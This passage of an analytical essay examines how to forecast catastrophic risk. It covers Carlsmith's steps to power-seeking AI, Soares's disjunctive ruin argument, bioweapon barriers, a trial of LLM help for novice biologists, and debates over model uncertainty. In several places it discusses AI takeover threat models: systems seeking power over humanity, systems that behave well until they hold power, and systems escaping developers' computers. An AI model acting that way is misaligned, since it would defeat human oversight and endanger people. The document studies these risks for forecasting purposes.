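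Schubert claimed only that forecasters expect people to sleepwalk into disaster more often than they actually do. He said this is one reason to lower a forecast of disaster, though other reasons may outweigh it. He also recognized that a hopeful forecast, like a gloomy one, can make itself false if it persuades people to relax.

### Attack improves and defence stands still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a similar objection to AI 2027, a detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its scenario, companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone by 2030 with engineered germs that spread quietly through the world's cities until a chemical spray makes them lethal. Buterin replied in July in an essay that Kokotajlo reposted with his own comments as *Vitalik’s Response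 to AI 2027* (2025).

Buterin objected that in this ending the AI's power to attack grows enormously while everyone else's power to defend stays about the same. Yet the scenario also expects a cure for cancer by 2029. He argued that people with such medicine would also have better ways to stop a plague, such as air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, sensors that detect new diseases, and vaccines made very quickly. He made the same argument about hacking and persuasion. If AI can find flaws in software, defenders can use it to find and fix them first, and people could have their own AI systems to warn them when another is manipulating them.

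The scenario keeps raising the thief's 50% chance of obtaining the invented technology but never lowers the defences' 40% chance of failing. A forecast that counts how a technology helps attackers but not how it helps defenders will overstate the risk, unless there is a reason why only attackers would benefit.

The remedies might not be enough in this case, for two reasons. First, defences have to be in place before the attack, and being able to cure cancer does not mean that every school and office has air filters. An attacker can also choose a city or disease that nobody has prepared for. Second, by the time of the scenario's attack, governments have handed much of the economy and the armed forces over to the AI, so the attacker controls the defenders' best tools. Buterin's defences would work only if enough of them stayed under someone else's control, which is why he wants people to have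 AI systems that they control themselves, rather than systems controlled by a single company or government. His reply shows that the scenario left out important remedies, but it does not show that anyone would build them in time.

### When remedies arrive

With both the rescued projects and the solar panels, people could see the problem, had years to work on it, and could try again when a solution fell short. Somebody able to act also stood to gain by acting. The managers of Owen Falls needed customers, and every maker of solar panels wanted to undercut its rivals. Schubert's own conditions are similar, since they concern whether people see the disaster in time and whether they can then act.

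The damage to the ozone layer met all four conditions. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. The damage built up slowly enough for governments to tighten the agreement several times as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

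Chemical companies at first resisted limits on CFCs, but they accepted them once they had substitutes to sell. Electronics firms, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, found that they could wash many boards with water or skip the cleaning altogether. The ozone layer is now recovering. However, some of the substitutes strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

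No unforeseen remedy saved the cod off Newfoundland. In the late 1980s inshore fishermen complained that their catches were shrinking, and government scientists realized that they had overestimated the number of fish. They advised Canada to cut the catch by about half, but ministers made a much smaller cut because thousands of jobs depended on the fishery. By 1992 the stock had fallen to around 1% of its former size, and the government had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Three decades later the stock was still far below its former size.

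There had been a warning about the cod, but it was less clear than the ozone hole because trawlers further out could still find dense schools. Ministers had a few years to act and could try again each year when they set a new catch limit. But neither ministers nor fishermen had a motive to cut the catch. A fisherman who held back would lose income and leave the fish for somebody else, and a minister who closed the fishery early would be blamed for the closure, with no disaster to show that it had been needed. Two cases can't show how often each condition decides the outcome, but the cod case refutes the idea that people will deal with any danger they can see.

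*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a complex system like civilization has far more ways to fail than to keep working, and that feedback about existential threats is too loose to keep it on course. A commenter replied that by this logic it should be easy to wipe out mosquitoes, which are complex too. People also reproduce, recover and adapt, but mosquitoes have had many chances to adapt because killing them in one place leaves plenty alive elsewhere. People would have to survive a catastrophe that reaches everybody at once on the first try, so they can learn only from smaller accidents of the same kind. Such accidents sometimes prompt action, as when AI companies paused some of their training in 2026.

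An allowance for unforeseen remedies should therefore differ from route to route. Suppose that three of the five routes to catastrophe from the invented technology usually begin with small accidents. On each of these, people have a 50% chance of noticing in time and cutting the risk from 4% to 1%, so the average risk is 2.5%. The other two routes give no warning, so their risk stays at 4%. The total risk is then 1 − 0.975³ × 0.96², or about 14.6%, compared with the model's 18.5%. The two sudden routes account for more than half of that remaining risk. The forecaster should make this reduction only after asking how the experts arrived at the original figures. If they already assumed that people would strengthen the defences after a small accident, she would be counting the same remedy twice.

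## Obstacles for the dangerous project and routes around them

If unknown facts usually make a hard project harder, as Yudkowsky argued with his rocket analogy, they should also hamper a thief, a terrorist group or an AI system trying to seize power. How much this lowers the risk depends on how many routes the difficulties block and whether the thief, group or AI can get around those difficulties.

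Suppose the analyst of the invented technology overlooked that the thief needs a part few suppliers sell, and the thief has a 70% chance of getting it. The probability of the theft route falls from 4% to 0.04 × 0.7, or 2.8%. The total risk only falls from 18.5% to 17.4%, because the other four routes are still open. If each of those also has an overlooked obstacle of the same size, the total falls to 1 − 0.972⁵, or about 13.2%.

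A single overlooked route can offset all five obstacles. For example, a careless employee might publish the design, with about a 6% chance that catastrophe follows. The total would then return to 18.5%, and an analyst who had missed the route and all five obstacles would have the right figure by luck.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters disagree about which kind of omission matters more for AI. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he first put the risk at 5%, follows one broad route to catastrophe. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He gives each step along the route a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

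| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
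| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith had already allowed for some remedies in these numbers. He gave the fourth step a 35% chance of failing, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and because companies have good reason to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

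### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people who break an event into many steps and multiply the probabilities nearly always get too low an answer. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* also uses, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning at 75%.

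The main mistake is to estimate the chances of the later steps without considering what success at the earlier ones would show. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, he has a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying these chances for six stages gives a 1.6% chance of passing them all. But a strong candidate passes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and a weak one almost never does, so his actual chance is about 27%. If he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is about 81%.

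Arbital lists other causes. People avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic will be tempted to add them. Some stages also turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

Silver's forecast is famous because Trump won, so it isn't evidence of how often such forecasts fail. A better reason to distrust six 50% steps is that seventeen well-known candidates ran for that nomination, and treating each of them as Silver treated Trump would have given them a combined chance of only about 27%, although somebody had to win.

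Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote his report. He made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he also tried a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. The three-step version is a weak check because he had chosen its numbers to agree with the longer version, and he doubted that it removed much bias. He also pointed out that a forecaster who uses only a few steps, or guesses the answer directly, can overlook how many things have to happen.

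He called his figures "lower bounds", since a catastrophe could occur without every step on the list. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He thought such cases might add one or two percentage points. By his own account, the routes he left out affect the total less than his estimates for the steps do.

Those numbers could easily be too low if the steps share causes. If AI abilities improve in sudden jumps, researchers will have less time to make systems safe and governments will have less time to stop a system that seeks power. Anyone who learned that the third step had happened should therefore raise the probability of the fifth, though it is hard to judge by how much. Small changes also compound, so raising each of the first five probabilities by a tenth (from 40% to 44%, for example) increases the total from 5.1% to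 8.3%, and lowering each by a tenth reduces it to 3.0%.

### Many ways to fail

Soares also argued that Carlsmith's estimate was much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, mainly because he thinks survival requires many things to go right. He listed them in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures is enough to cause ruin.

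The list has three parts. First, the world has to allow a safe outcome, which means a leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and governments must not wreck it. Second, researchers have to solve alignment, noticing every lethal problem early enough to deal with it and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the developer's staff have to recognize warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and keep the technology from leaking.

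Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse by listing steps to make survival look unlikely. He agrees that the steps are linked. A civilization competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably solve others too, so adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity is much more competent than he thinks. He considers that chance small, citing the American response to COVID-19, in which he says the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

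Soares's estimate depends much more on his opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and would get each of the three parts right with probability 90%. Otherwise, it would get each right with probability 10%. The chance of getting all three right is then 7.4%. Doubling the list to six parts only lowers this to 5.3%, but doubling the chance of competence to 20% raises it to 14.7%. The response to one pandemic is weak evidence about humanity's competence, and that response also produced effective vaccines within a year.

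A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, describes the opposite of Silver's error. People who hesitate to give a step a very high probability may also hesitate to give a route a very low one. If there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 1%, the total risk is 18%. An analyst who thinks 1% sounds overconfident and writes 3% for each route gets 46%. The post adds that people seldom do this calculation and usually just call the case for disaster disjunctive, so nobody can check the probability of each route.

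### When every route passes through the same step

Even if all the routes are real, one obstacle may block them all. Suppose that each of the invented technology's five routes leads to catastrophe only if the damage can spread beyond recovery. There is a 20% chance that it can, and if it can for one route, it can for all. Each route separately has a 20% chance of reaching the point where this matters. The chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.67 × 0.2, or 13.4%. An analyst who treats the shared obstacle as independent for each route gets 18.5%. With twenty such routes, the same method gives 56%, although the risk could never exceed 20%.

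A commenter thought Soares's post relied on an unstated step of this kind, the assumption that an early AI system with the wrong aims would defeat humanity. The commenter considered that outcome quite unlikely. People might well fail to make an AI system do what they want and still be able to stop it. Carlsmith gave a similar step a probability of 40%, even after assuming a trillion dollars of damage. If that figure applied to all of Soares's routes, the total risk could not be above 40%, however many ways there were to fail at alignment.

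Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a poor defence. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. He also cited the board game Go, where only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. AlphaGo Zero, a later system, surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about three days of practice against itself.

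Bensinger called the Go example a strong hint rather than a proof, but even "strong hint" overstates it. A computer can play millions of games of Go without interacting with the outside world, but a system trying to overpower humanity would have to obtain money, machines and people's cooperation, and would learn slowly from each attempt. His examples are good evidence that AI can far exceed people at reasoning, but they don't show how much that would help against the other obstacles.

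### Telling which description is right

Each list can be restated as a list of ways to reach the opposite outcome. If catastrophe needs all six of Carlsmith's steps, preventing any one of them is enough for safety, and if safety needs everything on Soares's list, any one failure is enough for ruin. Counting the items therefore can't show whether Carlsmith or Soares is closer to the truth.

A better test is to remove one item and ask whether the outcome changes. Carlsmith thinks that if companies had little incentive to build power-seeking systems, catastrophe would be unlikely to come by some other route, and he says he would worry much less if even one of his premises turned out to be false. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution could make up for poor coordination, so developers with no time to spare might still avoid ruin if the alignment problem proved easy. Some items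 on his list are therefore less essential than they look.

Accidents that stop short of catastrophe would provide more evidence. If misaligned systems kept failing at the same point, perhaps because they couldn't keep running on hardware that people control, this would suggest a shared obstacle. If each new system got past or around the point where the last one had failed, Soares's description would look more plausible. These systems would still be weaker than the ones he fears, so an obstacle that stopped them might not stop a stronger one.

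### Biological weapons

Human attackers have left a longer record. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) connects this prediction with a common view that biological weapons are becoming easier to make, because dangerous organisms are widespread and scientific advances have simplified experiments that once took great skill. No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in those years. That is weak evidence of an obstacle, because very few groups may have tried.

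Programmes that did try to build biological weapons are more informative. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main obstacles are intangible. Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people can't fully write down and learn by practising beside someone who already has it. A recipe or a stolen sample does not supply it. Experience is especially valuable because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. Her later book of the same name, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, describes slow, expensive programmes that rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

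The same difficulties hampered smaller efforts, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy makes these difficulties worse, because people hiding from the police can't freely consult others or share what they have learned. Modelers who assume that a terrorist group has the skills of a good university laboratory therefore overstate the risk, even if the group has money and trained scientists.

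A group that fails on one route can still do harm by another, as Aum did. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, but in 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Unlike some germs, though, a chemical can't spread from person to person. The Soviet Union, with thousands of staff and many years to learn, did overcome the obstacles and build biological weapons.

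People disagree about whether AI weakens this obstacle. In an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley says it does not, because new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. But a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour without asking why he wants to know, which might replace some of the help that a secretive group can't get from colleagues.

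### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

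Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. They expected AI to more than double the success rate and the work to be easier than it was.

A risk model that used the 27% forecast as a beginner's chance of completing this work would have overstated the probability of this step, and of any route that depended on it, about fivefold. With only four successes out of 77, chance could have affected the result, but the true rate under those conditions was probably still no higher than about 13%, half the forecasters' estimate.

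The trial provides much weaker evidence about the effect of AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

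The group with AI did better on less demanding measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate points that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though no benefit is also possible.

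The participants' impressions fit Ouagrham-Gormley's argument fairly well. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show hand technique. People with AI came to see it as less helpful over the weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants who used AI most did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test this.

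One result, however, fits her argument poorly. Experts had expected cell culture (keeping living cells healthy outside the body) to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. The forecasters had overlooked how hard some tasks were and overestimated the difficulty of another, so it is misleading to treat tacit knowledge as a single obstacle of a fixed size.

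The AI models in the trial date from the summer of 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Specialized tools now make fewer errors in some of this work, and practised users may get more out of them. But the trial was easier than reality. Participants had a working laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Because AI systems are improving, risk modellers should record when an obstacle like this one was measured and expect the chance of passing it to rise.

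A risk model also has to account for the number of attempts. If one thief has a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle, twenty thieves who try independently have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. An obstacle that stops nearly everyone therefore protects well against a few attackers but much less well against many.

### Slow adoption

The obstacles to making biological weapons hamper people who mean to do harm. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that another obstacle would hold back powerful AI in general, because people are slow to rely on new technology for anything important.

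"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from developing useful products and getting them adopted, which are usually slow. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because they can't safely practise on real roads as freely as a program can practise a board game. Failures also make organizations cautious. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and one of its predictors was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

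Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. An AI system will have to prove reliable in less important tasks before anyone gives it control over something important. If a robot sent out for paperclips steals them because that is quicker, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They expect this to hold even if AI research speeds up enormously, because they think most of the danger comes from using AI systems, not developing them. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero.

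The obstacle is real, but it blocks some routes much better than others. A system that behaves well until it has power would pass every test in lower-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect, partly by inspecting the inside of a model. If detection fails, the trial period offers little protection. A system that broke out of a developer's computers during testing would not need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although people might hand over power fastest in an arms race. Their example of social media shows that companies can spread an AI system to a huge number of people before regulators react.

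*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that the effects of AI may be gradual at first and still differ later from those of earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of using past technologies as the reference class, because an AI system might look for ways around people who are slow to adopt it, which electricity and cars could not do. The evidence from past technologies applies best to routes that require one organization after another to decide to trust an AI system with more.

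Slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital that takes years to trust a tool for predicting sepsis may take just as long to install a system that detects new diseases, while an attacker needs nobody's approval to use AI. Suppose three of the invented technology's five routes require organizations to hand it important work, and slow adoption halves their probability from 4% to 2% each. The total risk falls from 18.5% to 13.3%. If the delay in defences also raises the probability of the other two routes from 4% to 6% each, the total is 16.8%. If it raises them to 8% each, the total is 20.3%, so slow adoption has made the technology more dangerous than the original 18.5%.

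## Doubting the model as a whole

A forecaster can correct a risk model piece by piece, by adding obstacles or routes it missed. She may also suspect that the model as a whole is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. For example, it may rest on a false theory or contain an arithmetic error. She can still allow for this if she can estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were.

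Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen whether the argument is sound or unsound, so the rule behind conservation of expected evidence gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used this formula in *Probing the Improbable* to show how people misread reports about very unlikely disasters. The experts who write such a report can supply only P(X given A), because they can't fully allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. The reader has to supply the chance that the argument is unsound and a *fallback figure*, P(X given not A), which is the risk she would believe in if she learned that the argument was unsound. "Unsound" here means wrong by enough to make the estimate useless, so a slip that turned 18.5% into 18.4% wouldn't count.

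### A one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is unsound adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

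Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed. They cite a study which found that journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Readers check the top journals more closely than the rest, and the study estimated that equal scrutiny everywhere would raise the rate to between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because journals don't retract papers whose flaws go unnoticed. They allow, though, that physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers.

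They also split soundness into parts that are easier to judge. The background theory has to be adequate, the model that the experts built from it has to be adequate too, and the calculations have to be correct:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the rocks. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the physics, but their model left out what lithium-7 would do. Errors in calculation are also common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained one. Most were rounding or copying mistakes, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact, so 11% probably overstates the rate of unsound arguments.

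For the invented technology, a forecaster might be 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model if the theory is adequate, and 97% confident in the calculations. The argument then has about a 70% chance of being sound. Her 30% doubt is about 300 times the one in a thousand in the first example, because she has much less to check a model against for a new technology than for established physics.

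### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that was just starting up when they wrote. Some critics feared its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the earth.

An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, had raised a similar fear about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

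The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw in its safety case. The safety case had treated the earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the accelerator was still safe, with a risk below one in a trillion per year.

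The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote the main analysis of black holes at the LHC. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, cosmic rays must already have made similar black holes, and the earth would long ago have trapped any that kept their electric charge. Only black holes that lost their charge could be a new danger, and physicists didn't expect a black hole to lose its charge without also evaporating. If one did, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

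Ord and colleagues approved of this structure because each argument protects against the failure of the one before. As with the two backup pumps, the protection is weaker if several arguments could fail together from one cause, such as a mistaken theory they share.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. With a figure that small, the first part of the formula is practically zero, so the overall risk depends only on the chance of a flaw and the fallback figure.

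To show how demanding this is, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and they wanted further study before anyone treated the safety report as final.

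A physicist could reasonably disagree and set the fallback figure at one in a million, because most mistakes in a safety argument, like the flaw in the RHIC case, don't make the experiment dangerous. The overall risk would then be one in 10 billion. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't settle who was right, because both sides thought harm was very unlikely.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is infallible. They answered that nobody can describe a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. They also applied the formula to their own method. If there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should be accepted, the overall estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

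### When doubt lowers an estimate

Ord and colleagues say that doubt raises their estimates only because they chose to study tiny ones. Nearly any fallback figure is larger than one in a billion. Doubt lowers estimates close to certainty, because nearly any fallback figure is smaller than they are. Suppose a model puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% but has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the fallback figure is 10%. The overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 69.5%.

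Rearranging the formula makes the general rule clearer. If m is the model estimate, q is the chance that the model is unsound and f is the fallback figure, then

overall estimate = m + q × (f − m)

Doubt moves the estimate towards f, and q determines how far. The table applies this to the model of the invented technology, which gives 18.5%.

| Chance that the model is unsound | Fallback figure of 2% | Fallback figure of 18.5% | Fallback figure of 40% |
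|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 13.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| 60% | 8.6% | 18.5% | 31.4% |

Two forecasters who both think the model has a 30% chance of being unsound can therefore reach final estimates of 13.5% and 24.9%. If the fallback figure equals the model estimate, even very strong doubt about the model does not change the final estimate.

This formula can lower an estimate, unlike Everett and Dezfuli's equation for rockets, in which unknown causes only add risk. It also covers every kind of mistake, so a forecaster who allows for unlisted routes separately must leave them out of q and f to avoid counting them twice.

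### Where a fallback figure comes from

A base rate is the obvious source for a fallback figure, but it depends on the choice of reference class. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two base rates for AI. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and by Alexander's account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Alexander argued that defending one reference class over another is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

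Both of his base rates are poor evidence. Nobody would be left to record an invention that had killed everyone, so the record of inventions has the same flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the case for the RHIC. Some of the extinct species probably evolved into their successors instead of being killed by them.

A forecaster can also choose a fallback figure by asking what usually happens when nobody has the situation under control. Lauro Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023) contrasts modern aviation with writing a new computer program. A plane crash usually takes several independent failures, whereas a new program usually fails the first time it is run. Someone who thinks advanced AI is like flying will choose a low fallback figure, and someone who thinks it is like a new program will choose a high one. But a failed program usually does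 no harm, so to get a high figure from this comparison, a forecaster must also believe that a failed attempt to make AI safe would be catastrophic.

A forecaster with no relevant information might choose 50%, as Alexander recommends for a meaningless question such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This doesn't work well for real questions, because the answer depends on the wording. For example, someone who gives 50% each to AI killing everyone, making everyone rich and changing very little has given a total of 150% to three outcomes, at most one of which can happen.

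The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks a first guess of around 10% is often reasonable for poorly understood dangers. He noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, perhaps partly because estimates for better-understood risks have had a chance to move away from the first guess. If nine in ten such dangers are harmless and the tenth is certain to kill everyone, 10% is the right estimate for each before anyone investigates, but most will look much less frightening afterwards. The figure is still a judgement about how often such fears prove correct, and nobody has a good sample of them.

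The forecaster could also use other people's estimates. Alexander cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%. But if those researchers were persuaded by the same argument she now doubts, their estimates are of little help in judging the risk without it.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should give very little weight to detailed arguments that AI will be catastrophic. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he points out that nobody had much idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario for AI's future, including the catastrophic ones, as fairly unlikely.

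Agnosticism alone would not favour safety, but Cowen also gives a reason to expect errors on the pessimistic side. It is much easier to describe destruction than to explain how a society will hold together, because holding together depends on countless adjustments that nobody can list. The longer a person reasons about the future from scratch, therefore, the more pessimistic she will become, whether or not the danger is real. Byrnes's missing heat-resistant tile is a small example of the same problem, and Sempere's filter on arguments would make it worse.

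Past technologies then suggest a low fallback figure. Cowen grants that printing helped cause religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. In terms of the formula, he believes q is large and f is small.

Suppose a model gives a 90% risk from AI. A follower of Cowen thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is unsound, in which case she would put the risk at 2%. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.196, or nearly 20%. To get down to 5%, she would have to be about 97% sure that the model was unsound, which seems very confident for an agnostic.

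Cowen could defend that confidence. He complains of nine-part arguments that depend on eight newly invented concepts. If an argument needs all nine parts, and each independently has a 69% chance of being right, the argument has about a 3.5% chance of being sound. But this calculation could be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the parts may be linked and the conclusion may not need all nine. Cowen's case is therefore much stronger against a long chain of reasoning than against a short argument supported by several independent reasons.

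Cowen expected some readers to object that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land safely. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, he wrote, and AI might at least bring large benefits and help with other existential risks. He also thought China would go ahead if America stopped, and that no international agreement was possible. This is an argument about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk were high. But people who have to fly eventually can still choose a safer plane or spend longer on repairs. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme.

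### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Replying on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accused Cowen of the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what to expect from it. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, also complained that Cowen called the danger "distant" without saying whether he meant 33%, 5% or 1%.

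Alexander tried to work out how Cowen might infer safety from uncertainty. One possibility was the rule that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He compared this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to lower the estimate. In the formula, a large q lowers it only if f is below m, and knowing q doesn't help a forecaster estimate f. But he quoted and didn't answer Cowen's remark that destruction is easier to describe than success. That remark is Cowen's best reason to think the pessimists' models overstate the risk, and it doesn't assume that the unknown is safe.

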